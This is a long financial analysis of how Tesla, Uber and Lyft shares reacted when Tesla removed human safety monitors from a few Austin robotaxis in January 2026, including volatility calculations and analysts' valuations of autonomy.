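**45.75% ÷ √252 = 45.75% ÷ 15.9 ≈ 2.9%**

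Options prices give almost the same result. An option is a contract to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and it costs more when traders expect larger price swings. According to Options Analysis Suite, Tesla's options implied annual volatility of 46.7% on 22 January, which is also about 2.9% a day.

An abnormal return of 3.1% is therefore slightly larger than one standard deviation. If Tesla's daily returns followed a normal distribution, a move at least that large in either direction would occur on about three days in ten.

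This comparison is a little unfair to the announcement, because the 2.9% includes swings caused by the market, which the abnormal return leaves out. Suppose the S&P 500's daily standard deviation was 0.8%. With a beta of 2, the market would contribute 1.6% to Tesla's volatility. Standard deviations don't subtract directly, but their squares do, provided the two parts are independent:

**√(2.9² − 1.6²) ≈ 2.4%**

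The abnormal return of 3.1% is then about 1.3 standard deviations, and a move that large would occur on roughly one day in five. It would have to exceed about 4.7% to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

By Options Analysis Suite's prices, Tesla shares moved more than 3.5% on six of the 19 trading days in January for which a daily change can be calculated, including 22 January. Three of those six moves were falls. Calling 22 January Tesla's best day in two months makes the move sound more exceptional than it was, because the description leaves out days when the shares fell by as much.

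Trading in Tesla's options was somewhat more unusual. A call option gains value when the share rises and a put option when it falls. Traders exchanged 1.54 million calls on Thursday, 50% more than on Wednesday, and the number of puts for each call fell to 0.54, the lowest of the month. Many traders were apparently betting on a further rise. But the total number of option contracts traded was higher on several other days in January, and Asianet Newsable described the number of messages about Tesla on Stocktwits as "normal".

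The announcement may still have had an effect, since price swings of this size can easily mask a real effect of 2% or 3%. The stronger evidence for an effect is that Tesla reached a new high for the day after the post, while Uber and Lyft fell in a rising market. The three shares had diverged in the same way on earlier robotaxi news. The size of the effect is uncertain, but 2 to 3 percentage points fits both the timing and the market model.

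### The rise in dollars

Tesla's 3.75 billion shares were worth about $1.62 trillion at Wednesday's close. Each share gained $17.91 on Thursday, adding about $67 billion to the company's market value. The abnormal return of 3.1% accounts for about $49 billion of this.

McKenna estimated that two or three cars were running unsupervised. Divided among them, the full increase in Tesla's market value comes to between $22 billion and $34 billion per car, and the abnormal part to between $16 billion and $25 billion. These figures are far too high to reflect the value of the cars or the fares they could collect.

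Investors were buying a share in what those cars might lead to. If they believed that a successful driverless taxi business would add $1 trillion to Tesla's value, and the Austin rides raised their estimate of the chance of success from 30% to 35%, they would value the company at $50 billion more, about the same as the abnormal rise. The number of cars would matter only as evidence of how likely the business was to succeed.

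The same $50 billion could reflect other beliefs. If investors thought success would add only $500 billion, they would have had to raise their estimate of its likelihood by ten percentage points. They might also have left the odds unchanged but expected the business to arrive sooner, or cared mainly about FSD in private cars. The share price combines all these beliefs, so a dollar figure can't show which of them changed.

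The $67 billion was a change in Tesla's market value, not money paid to the company. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the total number of shares, including those that did not trade that day. In early February 2026, Google Finance put Tesla's average daily trading volume at about 63 million shares, less than 2% of the total. A fairly small group of buyers and sellers can therefore change the company's market value by tens of billions of dollars.

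Tesla's shares regularly move by nearly as much as their abnormal rise on the day of the announcement. A move of one standard deviation, 2.9%, was worth about $47 billion at Wednesday's price. The per-car figure looks extraordinary mainly because it is a common change in the value of a very large company divided by two or three cars.

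## Why Uber and Lyft fell

Two or three Teslas in Austin could not take a noticeable number of customers from Uber, which, according to its *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), handles more than 40 million rides and deliveries a day. Investors who sold Uber and Lyft on 22 January were probably thinking of the competitor Tesla might become, one that would pay no drivers, own its cars and find customers through its own app.

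### What a ride costs without a driver

Uber and Lyft pass most of each fare to the driver. Wolfe Research's *UBER, LYFT Deep Dive* (2025) estimates that the driver receives $15 of a $20 fare and that insurance and other service costs take about $2 more, leaving the company $3.04. For a robotaxi ride priced at $26, it estimates that the car, insurance and servicing cost $6.97. At those costs, a robotaxi company could cut its fare to $15 and still have about $8 left for software development and other overheads. Uber could match that fare only by paying its drivers less.

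Some investors expect far lower fares. Tasha Keeney of ARK Invest said that prices could fall from about $2 a mile to as little as $0.25, Asianet Newsable reported. In San Francisco, Tesla was already much cheaper than its competitors. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) gave average prices from a survey by Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing services: $8.17 for Tesla, $15.47 for Lyft, $17.47 for Uber and $19.69 for Waymo. Tesla still had an employee in every car there, so it was probably subsidising the rides, and its customers waited longer. Waymo had no drivers to pay but charged the most, so companies that save money by removing drivers may not pass the savings on to customers.

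Cheap robotaxis would threaten Uber and Lyft less if their owners offered rides through the two companies' apps, but Tesla had no such plan. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that Musk wanted to go it alone, according to Fortune (2025). The same article cited a warning from Bloomberg Intelligence that Tesla and Waymo could slow Uber's ride growth and reduce the commission it can charge.

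### Profits many years away

A distant threat can lower a share price today because much of the price reflects profits expected many years from now. Suppose a company will earn $1 a share next year, its profits will grow 5% a year forever, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year. The share is then worth $1 ÷ (10% − 5%) = $20. The first ten years of profits account for about $7.40 of this and later profits for about $12.60.

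If news adds five percentage points to the chance that robotaxis will wipe out those later profits, the share loses 5% × $12.60 = $0.63, or about 3%. That is close to the falls on 22 January, and it requires no change in expected profits for the next ten years.

Scott Devitt of Wedbush made a similar argument four days after the Austin announcement. He wrote that investors were "underestimating" how much robotaxis might reduce the value of Uber's and Lyft's future cash flows, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Faces Rising Pressure From Expanding AV Rivals*. He estimated that about 40% of Uber's ride bookings came from the part of its business most exposed to robotaxis.

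Devitt was in a minority. Uber had 51 buy ratings from analysts, 11 holds and one sell.

### The Jefferies estimates

On 7 January, Jefferies had told clients to buy Uber shares, according to Financial Modeling Prep (2026). The shares had fallen 17% since late September on fears about Waymo and Tesla, which Jefferies thought were exaggerated. It expected self-driving cars to have "nearly zero impact on growth through 2027", The Rideshare Guy reported.

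The estimate assumed that Waymo would reach its target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026, more than twice its level in December. Jefferies put this at 1.2% of US ride-hailing and calculated that it would slow Uber's bookings growth by 0.07 to 0.11 percentage points in 2026 and 2027. The share would be larger but still small, at 1.8%, based on Wolfe Research's forecast of 2.9 billion US rides in 2026.

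Uber's 2025 bookings, the total that customers paid including the drivers' share, were $193 billion, so 0.11 points is about $210 million. Uber's adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs) was 4.5% of bookings, so it would lose about $10 million of profit a year. But a 3% fall in Uber's shares takes about $5 billion off its market value. If Jefferies was right about the next two years, only worries about later years could justify a fall of that size.

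Jefferies also estimated that Tesla's costs would remain "slightly above rideshare" even with a large fleet. If so, Tesla could undercut Uber only by losing money, and the main argument for selling Uber shares would fail. Wolfe Research's figure of $6.97 a ride suggests the opposite. Such estimates depend heavily on how many paid trips a car makes each day and how long the car lasts, and in January Tesla had almost no driverless service from which to measure either.

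A national average can also hide large losses in individual cities. Wolfe Research estimated that by mid-2025, Waymo had 22% of rides in the part of San Francisco where it operated. Uber's share there had fallen 11 percentage points since December 2023, to 55%, and Lyft's had fallen 7 points, to 23%. Investors who worry about robotaxis expect similar losses in other cities.

Uber argues that San Francisco is atypical because it is dense, wealthy and mild in climate, and has permissive rules for robotaxis. It also reported that its trips grew faster there in 2025 than in the rest of the country. Uber could still be losing market share in the city if robotaxis are bringing in new customers.

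### Uber's plan to work with many robotaxi companies

Uber gave up developing its own self-driving cars in 2020. It now wants to supply customers to other companies' robotaxis and take a commission. Axios counted more than 20 partners, including Waymo, whose cars customers can book through Uber in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix. The Canadian company Waabi has agreed to put at least 25,000 robotaxis exclusively on Uber's network. Under another agreement, Uber will buy 20,000 electric cars from Lucid over six years and pay the software company Nuro a fee per mile.

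Uber hopes to prevent Waymo and Tesla from becoming the only two robotaxi suppliers, according to Axios. With many suppliers, no single one could dictate terms to Uber, and most would need its customers.

Uber's main argument is that demand for rides varies too much for a robotaxi fleet to work efficiently alone. In Austin, Monday's demand is about 45% of Saturday's, and demand at the quietest times of day is about 5% of the weekly peak. A company with enough cars for Saturday night would leave most of them idle on Monday. On Uber's network, robotaxis can stay busy while human drivers cover the peaks.

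Uber estimated that robotaxis on its network in Austin and Atlanta made about 30% more trips a day than those in other major markets. Wolfe Research found a similar gap for Waymo's cars, with about 28 trips a day in Austin and 21 to 22 in San Francisco.

Uber also argued that robotaxis in a few large cities could not capture most of the industry's profits, because Uber's 20 largest US cities provide only 25% of its US profits. But Uber counted only trips within official city limits, and a robotaxi service can extend into the suburbs. Khosrowshahi was also "talking his own book", as Molla put it in *Uber has some autonomous ride-hailing lessons for Tesla*, because Uber already has drivers in the smaller places he described as hard for robotaxis to serve.

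The plan does little to protect Uber from a company that doesn't need its customers. Tesla has never joined Uber's network, and Waymo has since come to depend on it less. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that Waymo would end its exclusive agreements with Uber in Austin and Atlanta by early 2028 and was selling more rides through its own app. Uber was still on track to offer robotaxis in up to 15 cities by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Uber outlook hits estimates as Brazil competition slows trips*.

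### Why Lyft may be more exposed

Lyft has less business than Uber outside American ride-hailing. Uber operates in more than 70 countries, and deliveries of food and other goods make up nearly half of its bookings. Lyft bought Freenow, a European taxi app, in 2025 but still depends mainly on rides in the United States. California, where Waymo is largest, accounts for 20% of Lyft's bookings, according to Bose's *Lyft Stock Falls After BofA Downgrades On Autonomous Vehicle Risk, Retail’s Bearish*.

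Devitt advised clients to sell Lyft on 19 December 2025, four days after its shares fell on news that Tesla was testing cars with no one inside. He cut his price target from $20 to $16 and called Lyft "most at risk", according to Yahoo Finance's *Wedbush downgrades Lyft on autonomous vehicle disruption risk*. Jefferies, though very confident about Uber, rated Lyft only a hold, Asianet Newsable reported.

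Lyft is also the second choice, and customers may not keep three ride-hailing apps. Wolfe Research found that Lyft drivers in Austin made 31% fewer weekly trips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, while Uber drivers' weekly trips increased. The sample was small, and the analysts treated it as evidence only of the direction of the change. But Uber offered Waymo's cars in Austin and Lyft did not, which fits the analysts' view that the second-largest company loses most when robotaxis arrive.

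Wolfe Research's forecast for 2030 shows the same difference. Wolfe assumed that Tesla would have about 110,000 robotaxis, including customers' own cars, and 5% of US rides. Robotaxis would then reduce Uber's annual profit by $276 million and Lyft's by $259 million, although Lyft would provide fewer than half as many rides as Uber. Wolfe included $87 million in income for Uber from rides in partners' cars but none for Lyft, so the gap would narrow if Lyft's partnerships succeeded. Lyft planned to work with Waymo in Nashville and with the Chinese company Baidu in Britain.

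### Miami and the partial recovery

Waymo opened in Miami on the same day, which could by itself have lowered Uber's and Lyft's share prices, because customers there book through Waymo's own app.

Investors had known about Waymo's plan for Miami for more than a year, however. Peers reports in *Waymo’s Progress May Be Good for Uber, Too* that Uber and Lyft shares fell 10% in December 2024 on news of the plan. By January 2026, the two companies' share prices should already have reflected most of the threat. The first day in Miami brought few surprises, since Waymo was admitting riders gradually. The Miami launch also can't explain why Tesla shares rose to a new high for the day. Tesla's announcement is therefore the likelier main cause, though Waymo's may have added to the fall.

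Uber and Lyft each recovered roughly half of their losses by the close. Some investors may have bought after learning how few cars were unsupervised. Others may have sold on the headline and bought the shares back at a profit. The rising stock market would also have helped. Each would produce the same partial recovery, so prices alone can't show which caused it.

Shares usually close above their lowest price of the day, so the recovery doesn't show that investors had stopped worrying about robotaxis. Lyft fell again on Friday.

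### The February results

Uber and Lyft fell much further in February, when they reported results for the fourth quarter of 2025. Both forecast lower profits for the first quarter of 2026 than analysts expected.

| | Uber, 4 February | Lyft, 10 February |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in bookings | 22% | 19% |
| Fourth-quarter result | Profit of $0.71 a share; analysts expected $0.79 | Revenue of $1.59 billion; analysts expected $1.76 billion |
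| First-quarter forecast | Profit of $0.65–0.72 a share; analysts expected $0.77 | Adjusted EBITDA of $120–140 million; analysts expected $140.5 million |
| Share price after the results | −5.15%, to $73.92 | −17%, to $13.99 |

Uber's closing price comes from *Stock Market Today, Feb. 4* (Kohn-Lindquist, 2026), and analysts' profit forecasts come from Oninvest's *Investors didn't like Uber's mixed outlook for the quarter. Shares fell*. The Lyft figures are from Transport Topics' *Lyft Falls Sharply on Profitability Concerns*.

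Robotaxi fears could have affected prices more before the results than after them. From the close on 22 January, Uber fell about 6% by 3 February and Lyft fell about 7% by 10 February. Most of Uber's loss came on 3 February, when it fell 4%. Waymo had just raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, compared with Uber's $168 billion.

Lower profit forecasts can account for Uber's fall after the results. *Uber Stock Drops 6.4% This Week After Earnings Miss and Robotaxi Expansion* (Bleeker, 2026) reports that analysts cut their forecast of Uber's 2026 profit by 20% within 30 days, from $4.15 a share to $3.30. Uber's shares fell 15% between 22 January and 13 February, from $82.56 to $69.98, so the forward price-earnings ratio rose from about 20 to 21. If investors had mainly become more worried about robotaxis in the 2030s, the ratio should have dropped, because the share price would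 have fallen by more than the 2026 forecast.

This comparison is imperfect because Uber was changing its main profit measure to count employees' share awards as a cost, and some analysts may have lowered their forecasts for that reason alone. If so, the ratio could have fallen had profit been measured the same way throughout. Uber also planned to invest in robotaxi partners and buy some vehicles, so part of any real cut to its expected profits could still come from the cost of responding to robotaxis.

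Lyft's revenue was about $170 million below expectations, but the shortfall had little to do with robotaxis. Lyft attributed it to $168 million in legal settlements over its drivers' employment status. More worryingly, the number of rides grew 11.4%, while analysts had expected 17.3%, according to Mitkov (2026) in *Wedbush Notes Underperformance As Lyft Stock Dives*. Devitt cut his price target again, to $13.

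Robotaxis provided too few rides to explain even that shortfall. Wolfe Research put Lyft's US rides at about 715 million in 2024, or 179 million a quarter, so missing the forecast by 5.9 percentage points amounts to about 10.5 million rides. At 450,000 rides a week, Waymo provided about 5.9 million a quarter. Even if every Waymo ride had replaced a Lyft ride, Waymo would explain only a little over half of the gap.

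## Gary Black's argument that removing the monitors was a catalyst

Ten weeks before Musk's announcement, Gary Black, managing partner of the investment firm The Future Fund, called the removal of safety monitors the "next major catalyst" for Tesla's shares. A catalyst is an event that investors expect to move a share price by changing beliefs about a company. Black's argument helps explain why two or three cars could matter so much to shareholders. But he owned no Tesla shares on 22 January, and the news didn't persuade him to buy any.

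### A shareholder who sold

Black is a former Goldman Sachs asset manager who supported Tesla for years. In Fox Business' *Why Tesla is a cheap stock*, he predicted that Tesla would win a price war with Ford. His rule is to sell a stock once it reaches his price target, even if he still likes the company. Benzinga's *Gary Black's 2021 TSLA Stock Exit Dodged A 30% Drop* (2025) reports that he sold Tesla in 2021, avoided a drop of about 30% and bought back in at a lower price.

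On 28 May 2025, Black announced that his firm had sold the last of its Tesla shares, at $358 each. That was 188 times the profit per share expected for 2025, and analysts had cut their profit forecasts by 40% since January, according to *Tesla stock sold by longtime bull Gary Black on valuation concerns* (2025). Black thought shareholders had more to lose than gain from the Austin service, which was about to open. Wccftech's *Future Fund's Gary Black Sells All Of His Remaining Tesla Shares* quotes him as calling the risk "asymmetrical to the downside".

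The launch went better than that. By the close on 22 January 2026, Tesla's shares were 26% above his selling price.

### From November to 22 January

On 12 November 2025, Black wrote that removing the monitors from Tesla's roughly 150 robotaxis "would signal an imminent scale up". He also cited data from about 1,100 FSD users, according to Gary Black Tracker (2025), an account that republishes his posts. With version 14 of the software, their cars drove nearly 4,000 miles between critical disengagements, in which the driver has to take over for safety. That was about ten times as far as with version 13.

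A week later Black repeated the prediction but warned that the shares already traded at 180 times expected 2026 profit. On 2 December, according to Gary Black Tracker, he set a stricter condition, saying the catalyst would be the removal of monitors from "all Robotaxis".

Tesla removed the monitors from only a few cars, but Black called the news a "key positive catalyst, since it signals imminent scale up of unsupervised autonomy elsewhere" (quoted in Ashraf, 2026, *Tesla’s Fully Autonomous Robotaxi Is Finally Here*).

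Ashraf included Black's catalyst remark in the summary at the top of the article and quoted it in full under the heading "Fund Manager Cheers Announcement". Black's objections appeared only further down. There he wrote, "We continue to like TSLA the company; we don't like $TSLA the stock," and said that Tesla traded at about 200 times expected profit while Waymo and Baidu already offered driverless rides.

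Blockchain.News' *Tesla (TSLA) Begins Removing Robotaxi Safety Monitors in Austin* (2026) included Gary Black's doubts about Tesla's stock price in its headline. By Black's count, Tesla's rivals Alphabet, Amazon and the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were already completing about 750,000 paid rides a week without monitors.

### Testing the argument

For the removal of the monitors to be a reason to buy Tesla shares, four things would have to be true:

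1. Tesla removed the monitors because it trusted its software.
2. Software that Tesla trusts in Austin will also work in other cities.
3. Tesla will therefore expand soon.
4. The share price does not yet reflect that expansion.

Removing the monitors took some trust in the software, but Tesla removed them from only a few cars and had chase cars follow those. Tesla also had reasons unrelated to the software, because Musk had just missed his year-end deadline and would face investors on an earnings call six days later.

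A few cars are a weak test because a company might accept an error rate in three cars that it could never accept in a thousand. In August 2025, Black described unsupervised driving as one critical disengagement per 10,000 miles, according to Gary Black Tracker. The 4,000 miles he cited in November fell well short of that. If each robotaxi drove 150 miles a day and had a critical problem every 4,000 miles, three cars would have one problem about every nine days, while 1,000 cars would have about 37 a day. The Austin cars ran a more advanced version of FSD, so their true rate may have been lower.

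Tesla could plausibly expand from Austin to other cities, because customers already used FSD under supervision across the United States. But its robotaxis had driven in Austin for seven months before any carried a customer without a monitor. Success in Austin is little evidence of how the robotaxis would perform in snow, and no evidence of whether regulators elsewhere will permit them.

The weakest part of Black's claim was the word "imminent", because Tesla could trust its software completely and still need permits, cars and support staff in each new city. Black himself treated the timing as an open question on 27 January, when he wrote that the important thing in Tesla's coming results was what Musk said about when the monitors would go and how quickly the service would expand, according to Gary Black Tracker (2026). Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and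 Stalled Rides* (2026) reported that Tesla had 59 robotaxis by 9 June, all in Texas.

Black thought the share price probably already reflected the expansion. On 15 December he said that investors were already counting on Tesla's progress, according to Jain in *Is TSLA Stock Fully Priced For Autonomy?*. On 26 December he wrote that Musk's promise to remove the monitors was "likely already discounted", meaning already included in the price. Tesla's shares had gained 47% in six months, about twice as much as the Magnificent Seven, a group of very large technology companies that includes Tesla.

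If the share price already included the removal, the removal could hardly also have been a catalyst. The missed deadline may partly resolve this contradiction. Tesla's shares fell 13% in the four weeks to 20 January, and some investors may have sold because they had stopped believing the promise, in which case the news could have surprised them.

### Why good technology was not enough

A person can believe that Tesla's software works, that it will work elsewhere and that expansion is near, and still decline to buy because the shares cost too much. Black's usual measure is the PEG ratio, which divides the price-earnings ratio by the expected annual growth in profit per share. On 19 April 2026, according to Gary Black Tracker (2026), he calculated it for Tesla from a price-earnings ratio of 200 and growth of 37% a year:

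**200 ÷ 37 = 5.4**

He put the ratio for other very large technology companies at 2.0 to 2.5. To bring Tesla's down to 2.5 at the same share price, profits would have to grow 80% a year, which would raise them more than tenfold over four years, compared with about 3.5-fold at 37% a year.

The PEG ratio is crude, since it covers only a few years of growth. A robotaxi business that earned most of its profits after 2030 would look too expensive by this measure. Black's price target looks further ahead. In August 2025 he explained how he had reached $310, according to Gary Black Tracker:

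- **Profit in 2030:** $12.50 a share, when the average analyst forecast was $8.75.
- **Price-earnings ratio in 2030:** a PEG of 1.75 and growth of 25% a year, which give a ratio of about 44.
- **Share price in 2030:** $12.50 × 44 = $550.
- **Value in August 2025:** $550 discounted at 13.6% a year for four and a half years, or $310.

Black was much more optimistic about Tesla's profits than the average analyst, but he still valued the shares below the $358 at which he had sold. By the same method, discounting over the four remaining years, the 22 January close of $449.36 would require a 2030 profit of about $17 a share, nearly twice the analysts' forecast.

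But the result depends heavily on the PEG he chose. At 2.5, the top of the range he later gave for other large technology companies, his profit forecast would support a price of about $469 in January. Someone who agreed with Black about Tesla's future profits could therefore have reasonably bought the shares at $449.

Black also objects to how Tesla's supporters forecast robotaxi profits. They multiply trips per day by miles per trip and profit per mile, which gives the profit a fleet could earn if every car stayed busy. He would start from the size of the market and estimate Tesla's share of it.

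The two methods can give very different results. Suppose Tesla had a million robotaxis in the United States, each making 20 five-mile trips a day at a profit of 50 cents a mile. They would earn about $18 billion a year and provide 7.3 billion rides, two and a half times Wolfe Research's forecast for all US ride-hailing in 2026. If cheap fares tripled the market and Tesla won 20% of it, Tesla would earn about $4.4 billion at the same profit per mile.

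Tesla's supporters could answer that tripling is too low an estimate. If robotaxis became cheap enough to replace private cars, the market would include most journeys by road. Black's method is still better because it requires a forecaster to say where the customers will come from, but it can't determine how large the market will be.

### Why Black expects several winners

Four days before the announcement, Black told a Tesla supporter that his own question was about "competitive advantage, not product superiority" (Shaikh, 2026, *Gary Black Says Tesla Won't Be 'Winner-Take-All'*). Tesla could have the best software and still earn ordinary profits if its rivals' software was good enough. Black noted that only about 15% of Tesla's customers used FSD, and blamed poor awareness of its benefits. He has repeatedly urged Tesla to advertise.

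Black had heard similar claims about electric cars. Around 2021, some of Tesla's supporters expected it to sell 20 million a year by 2030, a forecast he called "preposterous", according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Wall Street's Tesla Robotaxi Skepticism Comes Down to Market* (2026). Others wrongly told him that Tesla's competitors would go bankrupt.

Nvidia's Alpamayo models for other carmakers strengthened Black's view. On 7 January, he wrote that driving without supervision was "about to become table stakes for every automobile manufacturer", meaning the minimum needed to stay in business. Musk expected Nvidia's technology to take five or six years to put competitive pressure on Tesla, according to *Gary Black Says Tesla Won't Be Alone In Solving Autonomy* (Shaikh, 2026).

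The 750,000 weekly rides are good evidence that Tesla is not the only company able to run taxis without monitors, but much weaker evidence that its rivals can do so as cheaply. Tesla could still win most of the market if its cars cost far less to run, and Black includes "relative cost advantage" among the factors that will decide its share. Nvidia's models were newer still and had no comparable record of paid driverless rides.

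Black thought Uber would benefit if many carmakers could build robotaxis, because most would need its customers and Uber would not have to own the cars. According to Benzinga, he estimated that removing the driver could eventually halve the cost of an Uber ride. He compared Uber to Amazon in 2013, which had succeeded by selling other companies' products. On this view, investors who sold Uber on 22 January had misjudged the threat to the company.

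In April 2026 Black wrote that ride-hailing platforms with drivers would "likely become extinct within 5 years". That prediction fits poorly with Uber's defence, which relies on human drivers to cover the busiest hours. Without them, Uber would have to rely on its customers' loyalty to its app.

### What Black said later in 2026

In January, Black treated the removal of a few monitors as a sign of expansion, but by 10 February he wanted to see the expansion itself. *Tesla To $500?* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that he said "hundreds" of unmonitored robotaxis in new cities beyond Austin and the Bay Area could lift Tesla to $500, about 17% above its price that day.

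In March, Jefferies analysts reported that 13 of their 15 Robotaxi rides in Austin had a monitor aboard. Black responded that "Safety monitors aren't scalable", according to Stocktwits' *Tesla Robotaxis Underperform Rideshare In Austin On Key Metrics Despite Heavy Discounting*. On 2 April, Tesla closed at $360.59, less than $3 above the price he had sold at ten months earlier. He described the sale as the "right call" in Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Exiting Tesla Position Last Year Was The 'Right Call'* (2026).

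On 27 April Black wrote that he was "far more aligned" with investors who owned Tesla than with those betting against it, and that the company had a better chance than any other carmaker to profit from unsupervised driving over the next 12 to 18 months. But he argued that the share price already reflected the expectation that Tesla would succeed.

Tesla's shares fell 14.5% on 23 July, after management said it would keep the robotaxi fleet small while it worked on operational problems. Black said investors had been "way too aggressive" in assuming Tesla would get there first, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Tesla's 14% Post-Earnings Selloff Shows Investors Took Management's 'Caution'* (2026). But Tesla had reported a quarterly profit of 33 cents a share when analysts expected 50, so the robotaxi news can't fully explain the fall.

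In August, Black again expected good news for Tesla's share price but didn't want to own the stock. He predicted that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, would offer to buy Tesla at a premium of about 20%. He had "low interest" in Tesla at 195 times expected profit, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Has ‘Low Interest’ in Tesla Stock at Current Price* (2026). He expected SpaceX to pay in its own shares, and those shares to lose value before the deal closed.

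Black's main objections were the same in September. He noted in Benzinga's *Gary Black Warns Tesla Risks Falling Behind in the Self-Driving Race* (2026) that analysts had cut their forecast of Tesla's 2028 profit by 28% in a year, to $3.14 a share. At about $356, the shares still cost 113 times that forecast.

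## How analysts valued autonomy and Optimus after the news

Tesla delivered about 9% fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, its second annual decline in a row. Fourth-quarter deliveries fell 16%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tesla Expected to Reach $2 Trillion Market Cap Within a Year*. The Irish Times' *Tesla to sell Optimus robots to public next year, Elon Musk says* (2026) blamed ageing models and the loss of American incentives for electric cars. Yet on 22 January 2026 the shares closed at about 200 times expected profit. Investors who paid that price were counting on businesses that Tesla had barely started, and the ratio deterred Gary Black from buying.

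### How much growth the price required

At 200 times expected profit, a $449.36 share comes with about $2.25 of profit a year. Suppose a buyer wants a return of 10% a year for ten years, and that by then Tesla is a mature company whose shares trade at 25 times profit. Profit per share would have to grow by a factor of:

**(200 ÷ 25) × 1.10¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 2.59 ≈ 21**

That means growth of about 35% a year for ten years. If the number of shares stayed the same, Tesla's annual profit would rise from about $8.4 billion to $175 billion. If investors were still willing to pay 40 times profit at the end, growth of 29% a year would be enough.

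The ratio may be even higher than 200. Barchart's *Tesla Stock* (2026) put analysts' average profit forecast for 2026 at $1.68 a share, which gives a ratio of 267. The ratio of 200 probably uses a profit measure that leaves out some costs, such as employees' share awards.

Analysts did not expect this growth to come from cars. Morgan Stanley forecast that deliveries would fall another 2.5% in 2026, to about 1.6 million, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla’s Q4 Results Matter Less Than Robotaxi, AI, Analysts Say*.

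### Morgan Stanley's valuation

On 21 January, the day before Musk's post, Morgan Stanley called the removal of safety drivers a "precursor to personal unsupervised FSD rollout", as Molla reported. The bank expected Tesla to release unsupervised FSD to car owners in phases during 2026.

The bank's sum-of-the-parts valuation explains its interest in private cars. Andrew Percoco's team published the valuation in December 2025, when the team took over the bank's coverage of Tesla and withdrew the advice to buy. The December values per share below come from Awesome Capital's *Tesla Shares Slip After Morgan Stanley Downgrades To Equal-Weight From Overweight* (2025). The values from after Tesla's January results come from the brokerage Longport, except the Optimus figure, which is the total minus the other four.

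| Business | December 2025 | After the January results |
|---|---|---|
| Network services, including FSD | $145 | $145 |
| Robotaxis | $125 | $125 |
| Optimus | $60 | $60 |
| Cars | $55 | $45 |
| Energy | $40 | $40 |
| **Price target** | **$425** | **$415** |

Cars brought in most of Tesla's revenue but made up 13% of the December price target. Network services, which also include charging, maintenance and content subscriptions, made up more of the target than robotaxis did.

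Morgan Stanley left its values for robotaxis and network services unchanged after Tesla removed the first safety monitors in Austin. It had already included driverless taxis in its forecasts, so the Austin rides confirmed what it expected. The bank cut its overall valuation of Tesla by $10 a share, entirely because it lowered its value for the car business.

Morgan Stanley's $145 a share for network services, or about $544 billion across 3.75 billion shares, requires far more than the 1.1 million subscriptions Tesla had. FSD cost $99 a month, so the 10 million subscribers targeted in Musk's pay package would bring in about $12 billion a year. The bank's valuation is about 46 times that revenue. Software that let owners stop watching the road could attract more subscribers and command a higher price, which is why evidence from Austin mattered to the bank.

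Some Teslas may be unable to run such software. The Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley says Tesla stock upside looks limited after earnings* (2026) reported in April that Tesla might not provide it to 3.5 million cars with an older computer.

Morgan Stanley analysts later visited Tesla's Texas factory and wrote that unsupervised robotaxi miles "improve the underlying autonomy model", according to Molla in *Morgan Stanley says robotaxis could help Tesla sell more cars*. They argued that better software could then attract more FSD subscribers and help Tesla sell more cars.

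Mileage is a weak basis for this argument. Tesla's whole taxi fleet drove about 650,000 miles between June and December 2025. Customers using FSD drove about 11 million miles a day, so they covered the same distance in under an hour and a half. The taxis are more useful for learning about situations that private cars rarely encounter. Morgan Stanley gave the example of picking up and dropping off passengers, where Tesla has less data from its customers.

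### From 1,000 robotaxis to 5 million

Asianet Newsable reported that Morgan Stanley forecast Tesla would have 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026, about 30,000 by the end of the decade and possibly 5 million by 2040. The fleet would have to more than double every year for four years to reach 30,000, then grow about 67% a year for another decade to reach 5 million.

Most of the value therefore depends on the 2030s. At $125 a share, the robotaxi business is worth about $469 billion. An investor who wants a 10% annual return needs that to grow to about $1.8 trillion by 2040, or $356,000 for each of 5 million cars. If the business then trades at 20 times profit, each car has to make about $17,800 a year in profit. At 200 paid miles a day, that is about 24 cents a mile after all costs.

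Morgan Stanley built its own U.S. estimate city by city. It expected Tesla to have lower costs than rivals with more sensors because Tesla relies on cameras and controls both the car and the software. It acknowledged that regulators and bad weather could slow the service.

Despite these forecasts, the bank kept a neutral rating and a $425 target, 5% below the price on 22 January. In December its analysts thought the shares already reflected much of the expected success in AI and robotics, and they advised clients to "wait for a better entry". AutoGuide reported that they expected Tesla to spend $1.5 billion more cash than it brought in during 2026, while the average analyst expected a surplus of over $3 billion.

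### How a small change in the odds moves the price by 4%

Morgan Stanley's December report also included an optimistic "bull case" of $860 a share and a pessimistic "bear case" of $145. In the bull case, robotaxis spread faster, more owners pay for software, electric-car sales grow faster and Optimus does well. In the bear case, competition is tougher, autonomy spreads slowly and Optimus is worth nothing.

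Suppose these are the only two possible outcomes and the success of robotaxis decides between them. The share price is then an average of the two values, weighted by their chances:

**share price = $145 + chance of success × ($860 − $145)**

Wednesday's close of $431.45 implies a 40.1% chance of success, and Thursday's close of $449.36 implies 42.6%. That 2.5-percentage-point increase is enough to produce the day's entire 4.15% gain. Nobody can estimate the chance of robotaxi success that precisely, so fairly weak evidence can move the stock 4%.

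The example overstates the importance of robotaxis, because the bull case also requires success with electric cars and Optimus. If robotaxi success alone is worth less than the full $715 difference, the probability of that success would have had to rise by more than 2.5 percentage points to produce the same gain.

### ARK Invest's case for the fleet

ARK Invest, led by Cathie Wood, expected robotaxis to provide about 90% of Tesla's enterprise value by 2029, Asianet Newsable reported. Enterprise value is a company's market value plus its debts, minus its cash. ARK left FSD subscriptions out of its valuation because it expected the taxi business to dwarf them. Morgan Stanley could also welcome the Austin rides, but it placed more value on software for private cars.

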